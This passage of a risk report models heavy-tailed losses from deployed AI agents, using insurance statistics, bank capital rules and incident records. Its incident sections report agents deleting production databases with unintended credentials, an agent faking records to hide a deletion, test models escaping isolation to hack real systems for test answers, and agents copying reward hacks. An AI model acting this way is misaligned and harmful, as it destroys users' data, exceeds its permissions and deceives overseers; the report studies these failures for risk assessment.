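| Below 0 | It ends at a largest possible loss |
| 0 | Exponential: each extra £10,000, say, cuts the remaining chance by the same proportion |
| Between 0 and 1 | Heavy: far out, each doubling of the loss cuts the chance by roughly the same proportion |
| 1 or more | So heavy that the average loss is infinite |

In a heavy tail, large losses are likely enough that a few events can make up much of the total loss. Many sources use the exponent $\alpha = 1/\xi$ instead of $\xi$, so a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail.

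### The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem

A statistician could draw many curves through a handful of large losses. The case for this one rests on a theorem from the mid-1970s, which Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005), in *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method*, set out as follows. Let $F$ be the distribution of losses, $x_F$ the largest possible loss (which may be infinite) and $F_u$ the distribution of the excesses over $u$. Let $G_{\xi,\beta}$ be the generalised Pareto distribution, so that $G_{\xi,\beta}(x)$ is one minus the formula above. Then there is a positive function $\beta(u)$ for which

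$$\lim_{u\to x_F}\;\sup_{0\le x<x_F-u}\left|F_u(x)-G_{\xi,\beta(u)}(x)\right|=0$$

if and only if $F$ belongs to the "maximum domain of attraction" of an extreme-value distribution with shape $\xi$. In words, the widest gap between the true curve and the generalised Pareto curve shrinks to nothing as the threshold rises.

The condition is that, as $n$ grows, the distribution of the largest of $n$ independent losses from $F$, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a fixed distribution that is not concentrated at a single point. According to Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, this holds for all common continuous distributions. The normal, exponential and lognormal distributions lead to a shape parameter of 0, and the ordinary Pareto distribution leads to a positive one.

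The condition fails if the tail shrinks as slowly as $1/\log x$, which makes it too heavy. It also fails if there is a real chance of losing exactly the maximum, as when a bank limit caps many thefts at the same amount. In that case, it is easier to model the losses as they would be without the limit and apply the limit afterwards.

Deployers have to estimate both $\xi$ and how high the threshold must be from data, because the theorem gives neither. The usual ways of fitting the curve assume that the losses are independent and come from one unchanging distribution.

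### A worked example

Suppose incidents with an agent cost at least £10,000 each and follow a Pareto law with exponent 1.2. These numbers are invented. The chance that an incident costs more than $x$ pounds is

$$P(X>x)=\left(\frac{10{,}000}{x}\right)^{1.2}.$$

The mean of a Pareto law is its starting point multiplied by $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. Here that factor is $1.2/0.2=6$, so the mean is £60,000. To find the 99th percentile, set the chance equal to 0.01 and solve for $x$:

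$$x = 10{,}000\times 100^{1/1.2}\approx 464{,}000.$$

Pareto losses above any level follow the same law, with that level as the new minimum. The average loss beyond the 99th percentile is therefore six times £464,000, or about £2.8 million. The average loss beyond a chosen percentile is called the expected shortfall.

The worst 1% of incidents contribute about £27,800 to the mean loss of £60,000, so an estimate that ignores them leaves out 46% of the expected loss.

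The next table compares this with an exponential law that starts at zero and has the same mean.

| | Pareto, exponent 1.2 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | £17,800 | £41,600 |
| Mean loss | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| 99th percentile | £464,000 | £276,000 |
| Expected shortfall beyond it | £2,785,000 | £336,000 |
| Share of expected loss in the worst 1% | 46% | 6% |

The company with the heavy tail will usually think it is the safer of the two, because its typical incident costs less than half as much. But its probability of a very large loss falls much more slowly as the size of the loss increases. Under its Pareto law, a loss above £2 million is 44% as likely as one above £1 million, whereas under the other company's exponential law it is about 17 million times less likely.

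The 46% figure depends heavily on the exponent. For a Pareto distribution with exponent $\alpha$, the worst 1% of outcomes account for $0.01^{\,1-1/\alpha}$ of the expected loss, which is 66% for an exponent of 1.1, 22% for 1.5 and 10% for 2. A deployer can't tell how much expected loss its cut-off discards without knowing the exponent.

A large share of the total loss can lie beyond the cut-off even if losses don't follow a Pareto law. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, has a shape of 0, like the exponential. But if its mean is about seven times its median, the worst 1% of losses make up 37% of the total. Statisticians often disagree about whether a Pareto or a lognormal distribution fits a set of losses better, but the answer may not matter much for this purpose.

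### A limit that works and a tail left off a form

Now suppose a real limit stops every incident at £3 million, and that something outside the model enforces it, as in the calculation of an access bound. With $c$ as the limit, the mean becomes

$$10{,}000+50{,}000\left(1-\left(\frac{10{,}000}{c}\right)^{0.2}\right)\approx 44{,}000.$$

The limit saves about £16,000 per incident on average, although only about one incident in 940 would reach it. It cuts the expected shortfall from £2.8 million to £1.2 million but leaves the 99th percentile at £464,000, so a company that tracked only the percentile would see no benefit from the limit.

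A second company has no such limit, but its risk form caps the loss anyone may enter at £3 million. Its calculated mean is also £44,000, while its true mean is still £60,000. The missing £16,000 per incident comes from the one incident in 940 that exceeds £3 million, and those incidents cost £18 million on average.

The second company may not discover its mistake for a long time. It has about a 34% chance of getting through 1,000 incidents without one above £3 million. During that time its records would look just like those of the company with the working limit, so a deployer has to test a limit directly and can't infer that it works from the absence of larger losses.

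### Why bank regulators moved to expected shortfall

Banks have to hold capital against losses on the assets they trade. For years, those using their own models based the amount on value at risk, a percentile. A 99% value at risk is the loss over a stated period that a bank should exceed only 1% of the time.

The invented table of yearly losses for the invoice agent shows this weakness of value at risk. The agent had a 2.5% chance of a £300,000 incident and a 0.5% chance of losing the whole £3 million in the account, so its 99% value at risk is £300,000. If the account held £30 million and the chance of losing all of it were still 0.5%, the value at risk would stay at £300,000, but the expected shortfall would rise from £1.65 million to £15.15 million.

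After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, reached the same conclusion about its own rules. Its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) states that value at risk "fundamentally ignored losses that had less than a 1% probability of occurring". This gave banks a reason to hold positions that looked safe in normal conditions but could lose enormous sums in rare ones. The Committee first tried to fix this in 2009 by adding a value at risk calculated for stressed markets, but that measure was still a percentile and ignored losses beyond it.

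The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed the move to expected shortfall, and the Committee adopted it in 2016. Banks' models now have to average the worst 2.5% of losses, using data from a period of market stress. The Committee describes this as roughly equivalent to the old 99% value at risk, which is about right when losses follow a bell curve. In the Pareto example, however, the 97.5% expected shortfall is £1.3 million, nearly three times the 99th percentile.

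Percentiles can also hide a risk that is split into parts. Suppose ten agents each have a 0.5% yearly chance of emptying an account, and otherwise lose nothing. Each agent's 99% value at risk is zero, so ten separate forms would show no loss. If the agents fail independently, the chance that at least one account is emptied is 4.9%, and the company's 99% value at risk across all ten is at least one full account.

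Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than a percentile. For a set of large Danish fire insurance losses, Embrechts and colleagues put the 99th percentile at 27.3 million kroner, with a 95% confidence interval from 23.3 to 33.1 million. They put the expected shortfall beyond it at 58.2 million, with an interval from 41.6 to 154.7 million. The uncertainty about the worst losses exists whichever measure a manager picks, and choosing the percentile for its narrower interval only leaves that uncertainty out.

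Adoption of expected shortfall has been slow. In June 2026 the European Commission delayed the new framework by three years to see how the United States and Britain would apply it, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026). Expected shortfall also applies only to banks that use their own models. Wood (2026) reported in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that BMO and UBS, two banks already under the new rules, chose the regulators' standard formula instead. The delay and the banks' choices concern a large package of rules, so they are weak evidence against expected shortfall itself.

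### Why the largest loss so far is a poor guide

People without a model often use the worst thing that has happened to them as their worst case. TEPCO set its original wave height for Fukushima this way.

Suppose a company has had 100 incidents and will have 100 more under the same conditions. If the incidents are independent and ties are negligible, the worst of all 200 is equally likely to be in either half, so there is a 50% chance that the next 100 include one worse than any so far. This holds for both light and heavy tails.

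The shape of the tail determines how far the new record exceeds the old one. Under the exponential law above, the first loss to break the record exceeds it by £60,000 on average, however high the record was. Under the Pareto law, that loss averages six times the old record and has an even chance of being at least 1.8 times the old record. After 100 incidents, a typical Pareto record is about £630,000, and the loss that breaks it averages £3.8 million.

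A single large loss can also change the estimate of the whole tail. McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, analysed 2,156 Danish fires from 1980 to 1990 that each cost more than 1 million kroner. By fitting a model to the losses above 10 million, he estimated that one in 1,000 fires of the kind in the full dataset would cost more than 95 million. The estimate fell to 77 million when he removed the largest fire, which cost 263 million, and rose to 118 million when he instead added an imaginary fire of 350 million to the original data.

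McNeil advises analysts to check their largest data points carefully and to be wary of discarding them as outliers. A strange and costly incident may be the most informative entry in a company's records, but companies are easily tempted to dismiss it as a freak event that won't happen again.

### Measured tails in operational and cyber losses

Operational losses come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. Most losses from an AI agent would fit that description. Statisticians often use the Hill estimator to measure how heavy the tail of such losses is. They take the largest few per cent of losses, divide each by the smallest of that group, and average the logarithms of the ratios. The reciprocal of that average is the estimated tail exponent.

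Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect estimates from many fields.

| Kind of loss | Estimated exponent |
|---|---|
| Operational losses at banks, eight business lines | 0.7–1.2 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 |
| Detected fraud in firms | 0.65 |
| Wildfire suppression costs in Alberta | About 0.85 |

The exponent of 1.2 in the worked example is at the mild end of the range for banks. In the 2004 study, six of the eight business lines had exponents below 1, although only two were significantly below it in the statistical sense. *Modeling and estimating skewed and heavy-tailed populations via unsupervised mixture models* (2025) also found a very heavy tail in operational losses at the Italian bank UniCredit.

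The record of cyber losses is larger but incomplete. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) started with 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, gathered by the data company Advisen. Only 3,792, about 3%, had both a financial loss and enough information about the company. The estimated exponents were below 1 for nearly all event types and business sectors. Three of the event types resemble things that could go wrong with an invoice agent.

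| Type of event | Losses recorded | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, spoofing and social engineering | 179 | $0.55 million | $8.91 million |
| Malicious data breach | 719 | $0.53 million | $24.94 million |
| IT processing errors | 39 | $2.60 million | $86.36 million |

In every row the mean is at least 16 times the median. This is true of more than theft, since the third row covers faults such as software bugs in handling orders and purchases. But that row has only 39 losses, and one or two of them may account for most of its mean.

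Deployers should not use these averages directly in their risk assessments. Advisen relies on public sources such as news reports and regulators' notices, and companies often keep quiet about incidents if they can. Large losses are harder to hide, so the typical unreported incident is probably much cheaper than the typical reported one. The exponent is less biased because it depends on the largest losses, but it is still biased if companies conceal some of those.

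*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) also found heavy tails across categories and sectors, but it used the same Advisen data, so it adds little independent support. The stronger evidence is that different researchers found heavy tails in separate records of cyber losses, bank losses and fraud.

### Infinite averages and finite assets

An exponent of 1 or less implies an infinite average loss, and so an infinite expected shortfall. No company can lose an infinite amount, and any list of actual losses has a finite average. Chen and Wang accept this but defend infinite-average models because these models often fit the data better within the range that matters. In practice, the average of past losses may never stabilize, staying low for years and jumping whenever a huge loss occurs.

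Capping losses makes the average finite, but its value then depends on the cap. The table gives the mean loss per incident when losses start at £10,000.

| Most that one incident can cost | Mean, exponent 1.2 | Mean, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| £3 million | £44,000 | £161,000 |
| £30 million | £50,000 | £345,000 |
| £300 million | £54,000 | £711,000 |
| No limit | £60,000 | Infinite |

With an exponent of 1.2, raising the limit from £3 million to £300 million adds less than a quarter to the mean. With an exponent of 0.7, the mean roughly doubles every time the limit rises tenfold. Chen and Wang warn that adding a bound to such a model can give varying or even misleading results, and the right-hand column shows why. If the modeller chooses a limit just to make the mean finite, the result depends on that guess. But if the bank enforces the limit, the company's expected loss does depend on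 it.

### Where the theory becomes unreliable

The most obvious difficulty is a shortage of data. McNeil had data on 2,156 fires, but only 109 caused losses above his threshold of 10 million kroner. A deployer with 40 recorded incidents would have two in its top 5%, and no method can determine the shape of a tail from two points.

The estimate also depends on the choice of threshold. When McNeil lowered his from 10 million to 4 million kroner, the estimate for the one-in-1,000 fire rose from 95 million to 147 million. A low threshold includes ordinary losses to which the theorem may not apply, while a high one leaves too few losses to fit. McNeil found no rule for choosing between them. He suggests that an insurer pricing cover for very large losses might choose the lower threshold for safety, but notes that competition may push it towards whichever threshold gives a cheaper product. A deployer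 that wants its agent approved is similarly tempted to choose the threshold that gives the lower estimate of risk.

Past losses also come from past systems. Malavasi and colleagues call estimates from historical losses backward-looking and say they work poorly in a constantly changing environment. Agents change especially fast, since a supplier may replace the underlying model within weeks. Losses from before the change may come from a different distribution.

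The theory is least reliable when losses come from intelligent adversaries. Unlike a fire, a thief looks for the largest account, and may try again after learning where the approval threshold lies. Attackers also share methods that work, so their attacks are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution. Losses recorded before thieves discover a weakness are almost no guide to losses afterwards.

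Researchers who apply extreme-value theory to language models face this problem too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 309 harmful requests, each in 25 paraphrases, and used 30% of the resulting queries to forecast the risk on the rest. The forecasts were useful, but the two groups were a random split of the same set of queries, and a new kind of attack would not come from that set.

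An alternative is to search for inputs that make a model fail. Jones and colleagues point out that this can find failures too rare to matter in use, and can miss real ones by exploring the wrong kind of attack. They suggest updating forecasts continually during deployment, which makes the forecasts less vulnerable to gradual change but would help little against a thief who empties the account on the first attempt.

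### What a deployer without data can use

Few deployers have had enough incidents to fit any curve, and there is little data so far on losses from AI agents in general. The theory still helps deployers choose what to ask and which assumptions to distrust.

A deployer can start by asking for the chance of a loss beyond the cut-off and the average size of such a loss. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss that the assessment leaves out. In the invented table for the invoice agent, the chance of a loss above the manager's £20,000 is 3% a year and those losses average £750,000, so the manager's answer omits an expected loss of £22,500 a year. Both numbers may be rough guesses, but people can at least dispute them.

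Deployers are safer assuming a heavy tail until they have evidence against one. The measured tail exponents for bank, cyber and fraud losses are mostly around or below 1, and an agent that handles payments is exposed to similar errors and thefts. A record of small incidents does not establish that the tail is light, because a heavy tail also produces mostly small incidents.

Under the Basel Committee's revised framework, a bank may model a market risk only if it has enough real prices, for example at least 100 in the past year. Otherwise the bank must leave the risk out of its expected shortfall model and set capital for it with a stress test, which estimates the loss in a severe scenario. A deployer with too little data on a risk can likewise use its access bound as the severe scenario.

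Finally, a deployer can check whether its decision depends on the unknown exponent. Suppose it is considering cutting the maximum loss per incident from £3 million to £500,000, with losses again starting at £10,000. If the exponent is 1.2, the mean loss per incident falls by 16%, from £44,000 to £37,000. If it is 0.7, the mean falls by 48%, from £161,000 to £84,000. If even the 16% reduction would justify the inconvenience of the lower limit, the deployer can adopt it without knowing which exponent is right.

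## What the record of AI agent incidents says about the tail

A deployer with few losses of its own can look at incidents at other organisations. By late 2026 there were hundreds of public reports of AI agents going wrong. Most describe what the agent did, but few give the financial cost.

### Deleted databases and a lost television season

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database those businesses depended on and the backups stored with it. It did so in nine seconds, with a single command to the company's cloud provider. The founder, Jer Crane, described the event in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

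Crane said, according to the website Botcrawl, that the agent ran into a login problem on a test system, searched files unrelated to its task, found an access token and used it to delete the wrong data. Nobody had time to stop it. *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the disruption lasted over 30 hours and halted business for some customers, but that the company eventually recovered the data.

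Anyone at PocketOS who wrote down a worst realistic case beforehand could have named a deleted database, because an agent had reportedly deleted one elsewhere nine months earlier. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes that incident, in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent also faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). But whoever wrote the PocketOS worst case would probably have assumed that the backups would survive. An access bound based on the permissions PocketOS meant to grant would also have been too low, because nobody meant the agent to use that token.

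In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server and worked unsupervised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the loss at "hundreds of days" of production work. These are press reports, so they are less certain than a first-hand account. If they are right, the loss was easy to foresee, because an agent that can delete files on a server can delete the most valuable ones. A producer asked for the worst case would probably have named the finished season.

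### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its production systems. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company knew that the agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and it had found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

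Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills in an environment with very limited outside connections, and had deliberately reduced some safeguards. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. They also got into four accounts at other services. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, which had spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

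The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The most serious incident exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it before the library's security removed it about an hour later.

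One of the three models stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If the runs were independent, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of revealing the problem. But four of the six were attempts at one challenge, whose fictional target shared its name with a real website. A few runs of that challenge might have revealed the problem even if a thousand runs of other challenges had not.

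A worst realistic case written before these tests would probably have missed both companies' incidents. The targets were fictional, so a sensible assessor might have named a wasted test as the worst case. At Anthropic, the assessor would have copied "no internet access" from an incorrect specification. At OpenAI, the models were isolated but broke out. The assessor would have done better to ask what the agents could reach if the isolation failed, because the answer is any poorly protected system on the internet.

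Most deployers are in a safer position than these two companies were. Both were testing hacking ability with safeguards reduced, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. However, removing safeguards for tests is common, and the problem extends beyond the companies' own tests. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August that agents built on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

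### What incident databases count

Counts of AI agent incidents vary widely because each project counts something different. *The CASE Framework* (2026) analyses 62 documented failures, 48 of them from January 2025 to July 2026. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collected 695 incidents. Kumar and colleagues' registry has 487 records, including security flaws that researchers found before anyone came to harm.

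| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Thirty-eight percent of the records involve harm. That share would be lower if researchers had published twice as many demonstrations, even though the agents would be no safer. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates. Such an estimate would also require the number of agents that ran without incident, which nobody knows.

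The registry is more useful as a list of things that can go wrong. It includes some self-driving vehicles and other machines, but in 81 of the harmful records the agent was a generative AI system, and 34 of those 81 failures involved no attacker. A deployer that considers only attacks such as forged emails would overlook failures like those 34.

The incident record is much less useful for estimating a tail. Kumar and colleagues could not analyse financial loss or whether the damage was reversible, because too few sources reported either. The field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487 entries, so it can't be used to calculate an access bound. A campaign with thousands of victims counts as one entry, and so does a single deleted database.

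Many incidents are also missing from the databases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* compared two large databases and found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in one and 16 in the other, with six in both. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many tagged animals turn up in a second catch, and the same method gives 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 incidents, although the two databases list 30 between them. The true number is probably higher than 53 because both databases rely on public reports, so an incident that gets into one is more likely to get into the other, and neither can include events that nobody made public.

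### Missing near misses and missing prices

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report an incident, and they can report only what they notice. Anthropic looked for intrusions because OpenAI had disclosed one. OpenAI staff did not notice for weeks that a group of models under test was swapping ideas about how to cheat, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). A company that monitors less than these two would record fewer near misses and might look safer as a result.

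A proposed American law would fill little of this gap. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a bill from July 2026 that would require large developers to report only a short list of severe events, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill would also exempt events during structured testing, and this exemption probably covers the incidents that both companies disclosed.

Reports of even well-known incidents seldom state the financial loss. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" in its machine-written summary but gives no sum of money. The summary also omits that PocketOS got the data back. An estimate of the loss based on this entry could be too high or too low by a large factor.

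Old incidents also involve systems that have since changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August the company had added monitoring that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and had asked outside testers to verify their isolation before every test. The April intrusions are therefore a poor guide to how often such incidents happen now. Other changes increase the risk. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. A deployer that gives its agent longer tasks may also give it wider permissions.

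### Why many agents can fail together

Common-cause failure, which disabled most of Fukushima's generators at once, could have several sources among AI agents. One is a shared model. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80% of deployments. They also note that employees can fall for fraudulent emails, but that no one can change how all employees think at once, as a provider can by updating a model that many agents share.

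A single hostile input can do much more damage than its author could do by hand. A forged invoice that fools one copy of a model will probably fool other copies with similar instructions, and sending it to a thousand companies costs almost nothing. Shared tools have a similar effect. In Anthropic's tests, harmful code ran on 15 systems because they all installed software from the same library.

Those tests also provide a little direct evidence that copies of a model make the same mistake. In all four runs of the worst incident, the model eventually recognised that it was attacking a real system, but it never stopped for that reason. Four human testers might well have disagreed about whether to continue. This evidence is only suggestive because Anthropic selected these runs for having gone wrong.

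### How cheating spread in Vaid's experiments

Agents may also fail together because they copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and allowed the agent to give up and explain why. An agent that passed the faulty test had almost certainly cheated.

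In many experiments, the agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' code, often marked "accepted" or "rejected". The results below come from several experiments with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
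| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Even in the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it.

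Cheating can spread through a group of agents even if each one rarely cheats alone. Suppose each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating independently in the first round. The chance that at least one cheats is $1-0.93^{16}$, or about 69%. If an automatic check accepts that cheat and 94% of the others copy it, about 15 of the 16 end up cheating, whereas someone who had tested the agents separately would have expected about one.

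Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, put one persistent cheat in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem reached 30% when honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the cheating did not always last.

These experiments did not measure losses in deployment. No money was at stake, every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. One model accounted for 80% of the agents. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A company with ten invoice agents can't use this study to estimate its failure rate. But if those agents share a log of approved payments, the company has a reason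 to test them together, because the others might copy one improper payment marked "approved".

### Small losses and a short record

Most of these failures did limited damage. PocketOS recovered its data, and the worst intrusion in Anthropic's tests reached a fairly small database. Failures also seem to be getting rarer relative to use. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents with advanced AI systems of all kinds roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year. By those estimates, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years, but the total number of incidents roughly quadrupled. The report's appendix lists many biases in the data.

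The same report argues that the worst losses are growing. Its examples run from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy to a lawsuit alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Neither system was an agent carrying out tasks with tools. The largest loss also tends to grow as incidents become more common, even if the tail stays the same. Under the Pareto law with exponent 1.2 from the earlier example, four times as many incidents would roughly triple the typical worst loss. The growing losses are therefore weak evidence that the tail is getting heavier, but a good reason to expect larger losses in future.

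A short run of small losses can't rule out a heavy tail. Suppose the registry's 81 harmful incidents with generative agents were a random sample, which is a generous assumption, and none had cost more than £1 million. Under the same Pareto law, where the worst 1% of incidents account for nearly half the expected loss, there would be a 72% chance that all 81 losses were that small. Without assuming a particular distribution, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3.6% of incidents cost more than £1 million.

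Insurers also lack the data to estimate the tail, which they need to do to set a price. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to price insurance for agents using losses from invented scenarios, because no systematic claims history exists yet. It uses records of cyber losses only to check that the amounts are on a sensible scale. Using invented losses is a reasonable way to test how a policy would work, but the resulting prices are not evidence of how heavy the tail is.

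The optimists are probably right about the typical incident, but a deployer cannot infer from that how much of its expected loss comes from rare ones. For the invoice agent, the public record gives no good reason to lower the probability of losing £3 million. It does suggest two more ways that could happen: the agent might find a password that nobody meant to give it, or the bank's daily limit might never have been switched on.

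## How people answer when asked for the worst case

Without a useful record of losses, a deployer must rely on somebody's judgement of how bad things could get. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgement by asking people for a worst case and later comparing it with what happened.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students at a Canadian university who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student predicted when they would hand it in, then gave one date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could and another assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates.

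| Prediction | Average answer | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average to finish, and 19 of the 37 missed their worst-case dates. Hardly anyone should miss a true worst-case date. A miss rate of about half would be reasonable for best guesses.

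The average shortfall of 6.9 days was not statistically significant, so the averages alone are weak evidence. They also leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later. Students who gave later worst-case dates tended to finish later, so a committee could use such answers to rank projects, but not as limits on what might happen.

In another study, Buehler and his co-authors recorded students thinking aloud as they predicted when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of the students' thoughts concerned how the work would go, 3% concerned possible obstacles and 1% concerned past problems. This fits the idea that people imagine a plan and then adjust it slightly for trouble. However, the students who mentioned past experience were no more accurate than the others, so remembering it may not be enough to improve a prediction.

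A late thesis is far more common than a £3 million theft. The experiment shows how people respond to the phrase "as poorly as it possibly could" when the task is familiar, and there is little reason to expect them to do better when it is unfamiliar.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Researchers ask people for a low and a high value that should contain the true answer with a stated probability. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that when people give 98% ranges, the truth falls outside them 20–50% of the time instead of 2%. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv) reports that the truth typically falls outside 90% ranges about half the time instead of 10%.

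Expertise does not reliably prevent overconfidence. McKenzie and his co-authors found information technology professionals and students about equally overconfident. The professionals' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. In a study that Slovic and his co-authors describe, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. Because the engineers were all judging the same embankment, this is weaker evidence than seven independent misses would be.

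Claims that something is almost impossible are especially unreliable. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give on being right.

| Stated odds of being right | Implied chance of being wrong | Share actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 19% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 0.0001% or less | 10% |

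People may feel certain because they forget how much their answer assumes. Suppose the invoice agent's manager puts the yearly chance of losing the whole account at 1 in 10,000, assuming the bank's daily limit works. If there is a 10% chance that nobody switched the limit on, and a 2% yearly chance of losing the account without it, the overall yearly chance is about 1 in 480.

In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues found that people often know they lack information but don't know how to spread their probabilities to reflect that. Telling the manager to be humble is therefore unlikely to fix the worst-case estimate.

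### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when such a diagram is incomplete. Their full tree listed six groups of reasons why a car might not start, such as battery and fuel problems, plus a branch for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

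People who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 of every 100 failures to "other". A second group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Accounting for the missing causes would have raised their figure for "other" to 46.8, but they gave it only about 16 and attributed the remaining 30 or so failures to the systems still shown. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

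Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. They knew that cars have ignition systems, so they must have failed to think of the ignition system when the diagram left it out.

A more charitable explanation is that people might reasonably assume whoever drew the diagram included the important causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this by varying how credible the diagram's cover story was. They also tested whether people were unsure which branch a cause belonged to. They concluded that the main problem was how easily causes came to mind, and that uncertainty about the categories sometimes added to it.

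A deployer's risk form is a shortened tree of this kind. If it lists forged invoices, duplicate payments and software faults, the person filling it in will probably enter too small a number for "other", even if they could name several more causes when asked.

### Named parts and detailed stories

How a form divides up the risks also affects the answers. In the car study, splitting one branch into two made people think it more important. Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed support theory as a general account of this effect. In the theory, people judge the description of an event more than the event itself. In one of their experiments, people estimated a 58% chance that a random death had natural causes. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

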